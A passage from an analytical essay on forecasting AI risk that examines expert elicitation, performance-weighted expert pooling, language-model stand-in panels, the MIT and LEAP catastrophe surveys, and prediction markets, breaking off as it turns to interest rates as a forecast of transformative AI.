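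Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers dropped answers from two who had misread a question, so the last three rows rest on three people in group A and two in group B. The pattern is still informative. On the hardest task, members of each group ended within five points of each other, but the groups were more than 30 points apart, so the researchers would have reported close agreement if they had run only one group. The five final answers average 58%, an estimate that none of the five people gave.

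Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that competition problems are tidy and isolated, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The experts in the biology trial also had to guess what a test score implies about practical help. Murray and colleagues conclude that more competition problems won't settle the disagreement, and recommend trials that compare people working with and without AI.

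For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates per round, for ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. They differed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about attackers and damage grew with the difficulty of the task. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

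Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A correlation near zero suggests that an expert's ranges don't reflect how contested the question is, but a high one doesn't show that the expert is right, since the whole group may be wrong.

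### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

SaferAI gave each of its experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. As Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, experts answer perhaps ten test questions from their own field alongside the real ones. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each test question, the experts typically give a median and a 90% range.

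The first score, "statistical accuracy", measures calibration as the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with good 90% ranges should miss about one true value in ten. Such an expert would miss three or more in ten about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.16% of the time. The full score also checks the medians. The other score, "information", rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

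Suppose Dana scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for information, Eli scores 0.1 and 2, and Femi scores 0.001 and 3. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.003. With a cutoff of 0.05, Dana gets two-thirds of the weight, Eli gets one-third, and Femi gets none despite giving the most precise answers.

This filtering matters because poor calibration is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. The method requires extra preparation, and Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

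A fair test of the weights requires questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions, scored the pooled forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 42 of 49 comparisons about once in 5.6 million tries.

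Performance weights scored better than equal weights on the combined score, but not on calibration alone. Average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither is bad, and the performance-weighted ranges were much narrower. For most decisions, the narrower ranges are worth the lower statistical accuracy, but someone worried about a rare disaster may reasonably prefer the wider ones.

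Much of the improvement in point forecasts comes just from asking experts for ranges. In the same data, averaging experts' medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of pooling their whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median, and 1.65 times the error of doing so with performance weights. These ratios imply that performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Cooke and colleagues also show why analysts shouldn't average the ends of ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. This range is as narrow as either expert's, but both experts consider it very unlikely to contain the true value.

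This evidence is stronger than the evidence for other ways of pooling experts on AI risk, but it comes largely from the method's inventor, and an earlier independent check on 14 studies found that the method performed better in only nine. More importantly, the held-out questions are still test questions with known answers, and someone who is good at estimating last year's ransom payments may not be good at estimating how a future AI model will change them. Even so, a panel already giving 50 estimates a round could also answer ten test questions, and the results would at least identify people whose ranges are far too narrow.

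### Language models in place of the panel

Nine human experts provided estimates for only one of SaferAI's nine risk models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. They compared the two kinds of panel on the ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as attackers and damage were up to 70% lower. If just two quantities are each 70% lower, the total is about 11 times lower, and the two panels' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk differed by more than tenfold in some cases.

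These simulated experts supplied most of the numbers. In the resulting estimates, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

The two falls are partly an artefact of the ranges. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools of the time would cause friction for skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. SaferAI computes the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the number of attackers ranges from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, the mean is 13.5. If the range narrows to 5 to 15, the mean is 10. The estimated risk falls by about a quarter even though the most likely number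 is the same.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested more systematically whether language models can replace the expert panel. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's report.) Five simulated experts answer separately, another copy of the model summarises their reasons anonymously, and the experts revise their answers. This takes minutes, whereas a three-round human Delphi takes three or four months. Because the quantities of interest have no known answers, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that a reliable estimator would have to pass.

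The researchers first tested predictions of measurable quantities by hiding one result from a table of AI systems' scores on a hacking benchmark and asking the panel to fill it in. Across three benchmarks and two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95. They then removed information, which should make the predictions worse. On Cybench, the correlation fell to around zero or below when the panel saw only anonymous numbers. Finally, they repeated SaferAI's pilot with simulated experts. GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

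The correlations are less impressive than they look. On one benchmark, BountyBench, averaging the other systems' scores on the same type of task gave a correlation of 0.79, and the language models reached about 0.82 without knowing what the numbers referred to. On the other two benchmarks, the only comparison was the average of the remaining scores, which always has a correlation of exactly −1 with the hidden score because leaving out a high score lowers the average. In one published explanation, the model placed GPT-4o between a stronger and a weaker system and picked a number between their scores. That is a sensible way to estimate a missing score in a table, but there is no such table of success rates for criminals using AI.

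The match with human experts is weak evidence too. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from group A and the groups were 16.6 points apart, it was at least 11.6 points from group B. Nobody knows which group was right. Claude Opus 4.1's answers were higher than either group's and differed from group A's by 12.8 points on average. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the language model gave lower answers than the humans, so users can't apply one fixed correction for bias.

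Simulated panels also lack the independence that makes pooling useful, because copies of one model probably share most of their errors. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the average answers changed by only two or three points.

Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that passing their checks is necessary but not sufficient for the estimates to be right, because a real attack depends on defenders' responses and other circumstances that a benchmark score doesn't measure. Passing is still some evidence in a panel's favor, since a panel that failed would be useless. The most defensible use of the panel is to rerun a risk model under hundreds of different assumptions, find which inputs matter most, and then have human experts concentrate on those.

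### The espionage campaign of 2025

SaferAI's final simulations, run in October 2025, implied that the AI available at the time lowered the expected loss from state espionage. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

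This campaign counts against the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would mostly hinder skilled attackers, since a state-sponsored group apparently found them useful enough to do most of the work. It doesn't refute the model's figure, because SaferAI's scenario was narrower, with a top-level state unit stealing designs from a large weapons contractor, and one campaign with few breaches is weak evidence about the yearly total.

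It is harder to say who predicted the campaign. The AI Digest survey from the start of 2025 asked about hacking scores and OpenAI's risk grade for cybersecurity, but those questions concern what models can do, not what anyone will do with them. Scoring a forecast of the first AI-run cyberattack requires a definition, and reasonable definitions give different answers:

| What the question counts as the first case | Does the November 2025 report qualify? |
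|---|---|
| Any attack in which AI gave meaningful help | No, earlier cases exist |
| A publicly reported attack in which AI did most of the work | Yes, on Anthropic's account |
| A large attack without significant human involvement | Only if the remaining 10–20% is not significant |
| An AI-run attack that an independent investigator has confirmed | Not on Anthropic's report alone |
| An AI-run attack causing over $1 billion in damage | Very unlikely, given the few breaches |

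News reports already mixed these up. SecureWorld called the attack Anthropic uncovered the first publicly reported case of AI-orchestrated espionage, while The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* described it as the first documented large attack without significant human intervention. Anthropic had published a threat intelligence report in August. A January 2025 forecast that the first case would come within a year could be right, wrong or unresolved, depending on which row defines the first case.

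Forecasting the first reported case also partly means forecasting how well companies monitor their users and how willing they are to publish what they find. Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an openly available model on their own computers, the campaign might never have become public, or might have looked like the work of a large human team.

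The number of targets may be the most useful part of the report for risk models, because analysts seldom learn how many attempts failed. Attackers don't publish their failures, and companies often hide attacks. If three of 30 attempts had succeeded, the success rate would be 10%, with a 95% range from about 2% to 27%. Estimating how much AI helped would also require the success rate of a similar campaign without AI.

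## Two expert panels that appear to disagree about AI catastrophe

SaferAI's experts made estimates for individual steps of an attack. Two larger surveys asked experts directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the two surveys' results seem incompatible.

In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three Delphi rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks each at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 if governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

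LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. MIT's top figure is about 270 times LEAP's slow-progress forecast and about 21 times its rapid-progress one.

### What counted as a catastrophe

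Most of the gap comes from how the two panels define a catastrophe. LEAP uses the same threshold as the 2022 tournament, the death of over a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. MIT FutureTech's survey set the threshold at a million deaths, but it also counted losses of $100 billion, power failures across several countries, a global loss of privacy or irreversible authoritarian rule, even if nobody died. The research group told experts to use the highest level of severity that any type of harm reached.

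LEAP also asked about a smaller event, which is a fairer comparison:

| | MIT catastrophe | LEAP smaller event | LEAP catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Over 1 million | At least 50 | Over 10% of humanity |
| Or financial damage | $100 billion | $100 billion | Does not count |
| Or intangible harm | Yes, if global in scale | Does not count | Does not count |
| AI's role | One of 24 listed risks | Any AI-driven event | Any catastrophe AI directly causes |
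| Forecast | Up to 21.5% by September 2030 | 62% by 2050 | 0.08% or 1% by 2030 |

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". But some of the experts were thinking about financial losses. One wrote that scams already cost Australia alone around $10 billion a year, and doubted that anyone could keep the worldwide damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years.

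The 62% for LEAP's smaller event is the experts' median. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both said that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies

0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5% by 2031

This is only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose Anna gives the event a 90% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance of happening by 2031. Ben gives 62% and 50%, and Cara gives 30% and 25%. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But their own forecasts for 2031 are 9%, 31% and 7.5%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the three ranked in the same order on both probabilities.

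The condition in the timing question also adds some uncertainty. If respondents imagined an event that happens at some point, not necessarily by 2050, the 25% should be multiplied by the chance that it ever happens. That chance is at least 62%, so the answer for 2031 could be as high as 25%.

Switching from LEAP's catastrophe to its smaller event therefore raises the forecast from at most 1% to around 15%, and MIT's top figure is only 1.4 times that. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the definition, since an accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills a million. However, LEAP's definition may be stricter on financial damage, because it requires a single event.

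### Losses that reach $100 billion without a disaster

Saeri and colleagues first planned to count financial losses above $10 billion as catastrophic. They raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This suggests that an expert could add up many small losses over the five years to reach the threshold.

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime show how quickly such losses add up. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, compared with $10.3 billion in 2022. These are the median expert's forecasts:

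| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

If losses grow steadily between those years, they will total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 with slow progress and $240 billion with rapid progress. Both totals are well above $100 billion, even without counting other countries or unreported crimes. Whether this makes AI-enabled fraud a catastrophe depends on how much of it an expert attributes to AI. An expert who counts every scam that uses a deepfake might easily get a total above the threshold, while one who counts only the extra losses from rapid progress would get about $70 billion, which is below it. One of MIT's experts asked during the survey whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without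 AI.

The cybercrime forecasts are also lower than the recent trend. Reported losses doubled in three years, and at that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, but the median expert expects $70 billion even with rapid AI progress. The experts did give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. Three years is a short record and growth may slow, but the panel's forecast for METR's time horizons also assumed a slowdown.

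It is also odd that the rapid scenario raised the forecast for fraud in 2026 by almost a quarter. The two scenarios describe AI progress by 2030, but more than a third of 2026 had passed when the survey began, and progress in later years cannot affect fraud in 2026. Respondents may have taken the scenario as a sign that AI was already more capable than they had thought. They may also have exaggerated the scenario's importance because the question drew attention to it, as the biosecurity panels seem to have done with the virology test.

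### Adding up 24 overlapping risks

LEAP's 15% covers any AI-driven event of the required size, whereas MIT's 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. The MIT panel's chance of at least one catastrophe must be no lower than 21.5%, and it could be much higher. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Competitive dynamics", which received 16.6%, covers companies and states racing to release unsafe systems, so the resulting harm would usually belong in another category too.

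The same imagined disaster may therefore appear in several of the 24 forecasts. The two panels roughly agree if nearly all the forecasts describe one disaster, but if they describe mostly separate disasters, MIT's panel is several times more pessimistic than LEAP's, even about events of similar size. Another question about the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the risks would have shown which of these cases is closer to the truth.

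### What an average of 21% can hide

MIT's figures are means and LEAP's are medians. Suppose ten forecasters give these probabilities of a catastrophe:

1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 60%, 80%

The mean is 20.9%, close to MIT's top results, but the median is 7.5%. The two most worried people account for two-thirds of the mean. If LEAP's staff had run this survey, they would have reported the median, and the risk would not have been listed among those above 10%.

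In a large panel, a mean of 21% is compatible with any median from zero to about 42%, so converting one into the other requires the individual answers. The MIT medians are probably lower than the means, because Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and a few high answers then raise the mean.

The choice between mean and median matters just as much for LEAP. If only one expert in ten gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under slow progress, the mean would be at least 1%, more than twelve times the published median of 0.08%. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts, most of which a median leaves out, accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP's early forecasts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

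### Who answered and what they had to assume

MIT's panel consisted of people who work on the harms of AI, nearly all with at least two years' experience. Some nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. For the severity questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risk they chose to study. LEAP's experts include many economists, computer scientists and company employees who do not specialise in risk.

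This probably explains part of the gap, but LEAP's results suggest that it shouldn't be given too much weight. LEAP's superforecasters, who have no professional stake in AI risk, gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Generalists may doubt that AI will cause a disaster on that scale but still expect smaller ones.

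The panels also had to imagine different futures. MIT's main scenario ruled out new safeguards. When experts assumed "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Their estimates for five risks stayed above 10%. The description of the safeguards was deliberately brief, so experts may have pictured anything from a few voluntary audits to a strict licensing law.

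LEAP's scenarios fixed the speed of AI progress but left respondents to judge how governments would react. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of humanity. For those respondents, MIT's scenario with safeguards is the closer match, and using it nearly halves the difference between the two panels for dangerous capabilities.

LEAP's experts considered an AI catastrophe much more likely if AI progresses rapidly. Their median forecast for one by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median expert also attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. The institute's summary describes the overall increase in forecasts as roughly fivefold, which fits those for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid forecast was more than twelve times the slow one.

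### How the form of the answer changes small probabilities

Even people with the same beliefs might have given different numbers in the two surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and his institute's experiments show how bad the problem can be. One example is the survey in which the public's median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million. Bouchard (2025) points out a similar result for human extinction from any cause by 2100 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The median was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed the odds of events such as being struck by lightning.

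Odds make small numbers easier to express. A person can write 1 in 10,000 without working out that this is 0.01%, and the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million is obvious. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it does not show which mattered more.

Half of LEAP's experts gave 0.08% or less for a catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress, so they could use fractions of a percent. MIT's experts had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Those who used whole points could not give a probability between zero and 1%, so an expert who believed the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 had to either rule it out or overstate its probability a hundredfold.

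Offering five boxes may also encourage people to put a few points in each. An even split would give catastrophe 20%, close to MIT's highest results. The average severity for the top risks was about 3.5 on the five-point scale, and an even split would give 3, so the experts did not simply split their points evenly. But even with safeguards, they gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. We would expect this if many experts left a few points in the last box out of caution. Asking some of the same experts for odds would test this explanation.

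An author of LEAP's first report replied to Bouchard that difficulties with very low probabilities are a measurement problem, separate from the general effects of wording. The author added that LEAP tests how much the presentation of questions affects the answers.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Combining LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts into one number requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first report, from November 2025, seemed to provide these probabilities. It put the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030 at 23%, and the announcement gave a 28% chance of "slow" progress. If the forecast for the moderate scenario lies between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be between 0.3% and 0.7%.

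That calculation is invalid because it treats the 23% and 28% as probabilities. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard noticed the problem and compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had confused:

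- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey question was about the panel's share, but a footnote described a question about the panel's most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as probabilities of rapid progress.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

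0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Under those assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% implies that the respondent believes there is only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. If respondents instead misread the question and gave their own probability, 23% is what they believed. The published average probably mixes both kinds of answer. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread the question.

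Bouchard raised the issue on 20 November 2025 but could not persuade the institute that it was an error. After titotal took up the argument, the institute corrected its report and announcement by 2 December. The report now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording fixes the description, but it cannot show which question each respondent was answering.

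Karger defended the design to titotal. He argued that panelists may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote gives the institute something it can score. He said the design also separates what a stubborn forecaster believes from what that person expects others to say, and that the report's five main findings rest on other evidence as well. titotal accepts that the error affected only one of 18 questions but considers that question important because few of the others concerned AI progress in general. titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding a separate question about the panel's vote for scoring.

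Bouchard originally objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Offering this scenario as the lowest option could lead people to expect faster progress. The LEAP author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

By December 2026, each side was partly right. That autumn's proofs contradict the slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but they aren't evidence about household robots. Panelists in 2030 may have to choose a scenario that describes AI's mathematical ability correctly but not its household robots. The proofs also make it harder to rely on LEAP's 0.08% forecast for a catastrophe, because that forecast assumes AI will still be only a capable assistant in 2030.

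### A restriction two days after the survey closed

In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

People who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected the EU to be able to act soon, since its powers under Article 93 of the AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would make government orders unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use a model rather than its release.

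The survey closed on 10 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already public. Fable 5 had come out three days earlier.

If the question had covered any government order limiting access to a frontier model, it might have resolved within two days, and a 25% chance by 2028 would have looked far too low. Even then, forecasters could have argued about whether an export control aimed at foreigners is a restriction "on safety grounds". The institute said it would watch the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for government action that meets its criteria. If a company delays a model at officials' request, without a formal order, the institute will have to decide whether the government or the company restricted the release.

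## What prediction markets and bond prices say about AI

LEAP's panel could not react to the US order against Anthropic because its survey had closed two days earlier. A prediction market stays open, so traders can act on such news within minutes. Investors also trade government bonds every working day, and some economists use bond prices to infer whether investors expect AI to transform or end the economy.

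### From a price to a probability

Kalshi, a US exchange, sells "event contracts" on questions ranging from the Federal Reserve's next decision to technological breakthroughs. According to the law firm Steptoe, traders can buy "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, or "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects a "yes" share to pay 20 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying "yes" for less than that or "no" for less than 80 cents. Such trades push the "yes" price towards 20 cents. The price is therefore a rough average of traders' beliefs, weighted towards those who bet more.

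An exchange displays a single percentage, although its prices are compatible with a range of estimates. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion when it first sold shares to the public. Buying "yes" cost 11.1 cents and buying "no" cost 96.8 cents, so a trader whose estimate lay between 3.2% and 11.1% would expect to lose money on either purchase. The displayed 7% was the midpoint of that range.

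Markets still have an advantage over surveys, because traders can profit by correcting a stale price. On Metaculus, where users stake no money, many had not revised their forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared. Prices can also correct a reader's intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prices during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon implied the company would barely be harmed, a possibility the author had not considered but came to believe.

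Private information may be the strongest reason to watch markets on AI, since a few companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. An employee who knew of an unpublished proof could profit by buying "yes", which would move the price to reflect information that no panel of outsiders could have. Insiders already trade this way in other fields. In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) describes insider trading on the site as rampant, and *Prediction Markets Redux* mentions a US soldier who made $400,000 by using classified knowledge of an upcoming raid in Venezuela. According to the latter essay, insider trading should improve predictions, but the people on the other side of the bet may feel cheated. If they stop trading, the market loses the money that attracts informed traders.

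### Why small errors about distant events survive

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next nine years, and "no" shares cost 97 cents. The price implies a 3% chance, six times the true figure. A trader who knows the truth can buy "no" and expect 99.5 cents back, for a yearly return of

(0.995 / 0.97)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 0.28%

If a government bond pays 4% a year, the same 97 cents would grow to $1.38 in nine years. A trader who wants to match the bond should pay at most 0.995/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, for a "no" share. "Yes" could therefore trade at up to 30 cents, sixty times the true probability, without giving that trader a reason to buy "no". Selling early wouldn't help much. Even if everyone else accepted the true probability within a year, the profit would be 2.6%, less than the bond pays.

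For likely events, tied-up money has the opposite effect. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and the contract pays out in nine years, the same trader would offer only 63 cents for "yes".

Much of this distortion disappears if the exchange pays interest on the money in a position. With interest at the full 4%, the 0.28% becomes a small bonus on top of what a bond would pay, so buying "no" at 97 cents makes sense. But if the exchange pays 3%, the trader is again better off with the bond. Even with full interest, the expected extra gain on a $10,000 bet is only about $258 over nine years, before fees. A 2.5% chance that the exchange fails or resolves the question wrongly in that time would cancel it.

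Thin trading further reduces the reward for correcting a price. In *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, Gouker (2026) puts Kalshi's trading volume at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one. Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's valuation had attracted $319,365 in total. In a market that small, one enthusiastic buyer can move the price, and the profit from correcting it may not cover the cost of a day's research.

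Traders must also forecast how the exchange will interpret its own rules. Steptoe gives the example of a Kalshi market on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, where millions of dollars depended on whether the rapper Cardi B's appearance counted as a performance. Ambiguity matters most when the event is rare. If an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has a 1% chance of happening, and there is a 3% chance that the exchange will count a borderline case when no real attack has occurred, a "yes" contract that pays $1 is worth about 4 cents, and about 3 of those cents come from the ambiguous wording.

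No wording can produce a useful market on human extinction. A "yes" share would be worthless even if extinction were certain, because nobody would be left to collect, while a "no" share would pay if anyone survived. The price of "yes" would therefore stay near zero whether the true chance was 0.38%, 3% or 30%. Markets on smaller disasters could pay out, but someone planning an attack could profit by buying "yes" first. Gouker (2026), in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States*, reports that the US Senate has passed a bill banning bets on death, assassination and war, which might rule out many of the contracts risk analysts would want.

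### P versus NP at 5% and at 50%

P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Kalshi has contracts on whether anyone will settle the question by various dates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the price for a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in about a week.

The Riemann proof came out that week, on 20 November 2026. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have considered this a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

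Moving from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. That would be the right response if the week's news was 19 times as likely given that someone settles P versus NP by the end of 2027 as given that nobody does. If 5% was right, there was up to a 10% chance that later evidence would justify a price of 50%, so the jump alone does not prove that the 5% was a mistake.

There are better reasons to think the earlier price was too low. AI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other open problems in October, and Mowshowitz thinks the price should have been above 5%. The cost of tying up money can't explain the low price, because the contract had only about 13 months left. Someone who believed in a 15% chance and could earn 4% elsewhere would still have paid 14 cents. It is more likely that few people had noticed the market. Mowshowitz, who follows AI forecasts closely,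 did not know it existed until he saw McKenzie's post.

The later price may have been too high. Solving a warmup does not mean the main problem is close to being solved, and the jump came amid public alarm. On 23 November, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that an answer to P versus NP could break the encryption behind banking. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, and a proof of that would not break any encryption. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he has no strong opinion on the exact price for 2028.

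He is more confident that the contract for a resolution before 2027, which stood at 16% with 37 days to go, was priced too high. If the price for 2028 was 50%, the two contracts implied that a resolution was more than four times as likely on any given day in the rest of 2026 as on a day in 2027. That makes sense only if traders had reason to think a proof was finished or nearly finished.

Some buyers may have had inside information. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) takes rumours about the laboratories seriously because so many earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs turned out to be correct. McKenzie did not trade, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than the other trader's. If others stayed out for the same reason, the possibility of insiders could have kept the price high even if no insider was buying. Rumours can also be wrong, like the one that led OpenAI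 to start working on the Millennium problems in September.

Most plausibly, the price was too low before and too high afterwards. If the right figures were 15% and 30%, for example, the week's news should have multiplied the odds by 2.4 instead of 19. A resolution before 2028 would favour the 50% forecast over the 5% one by 10 to 1, and no resolution by then would favour the 5% forecast by 1.9 to 1. Neither outcome would show what traders should have believed on the evidence they had in November.

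Mowshowitz also thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are much too low. Because traders' money is tied up until a market resolves, the price of a likely but distant event would be pushed down.

### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that the prices of US government bonds contain a forecast of transformative AI. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information.) The market for these bonds is very large, and their payouts do not depend on anyone's definition of AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract their money. The later paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument within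 standard asset-pricing theory.

In a common version of that theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

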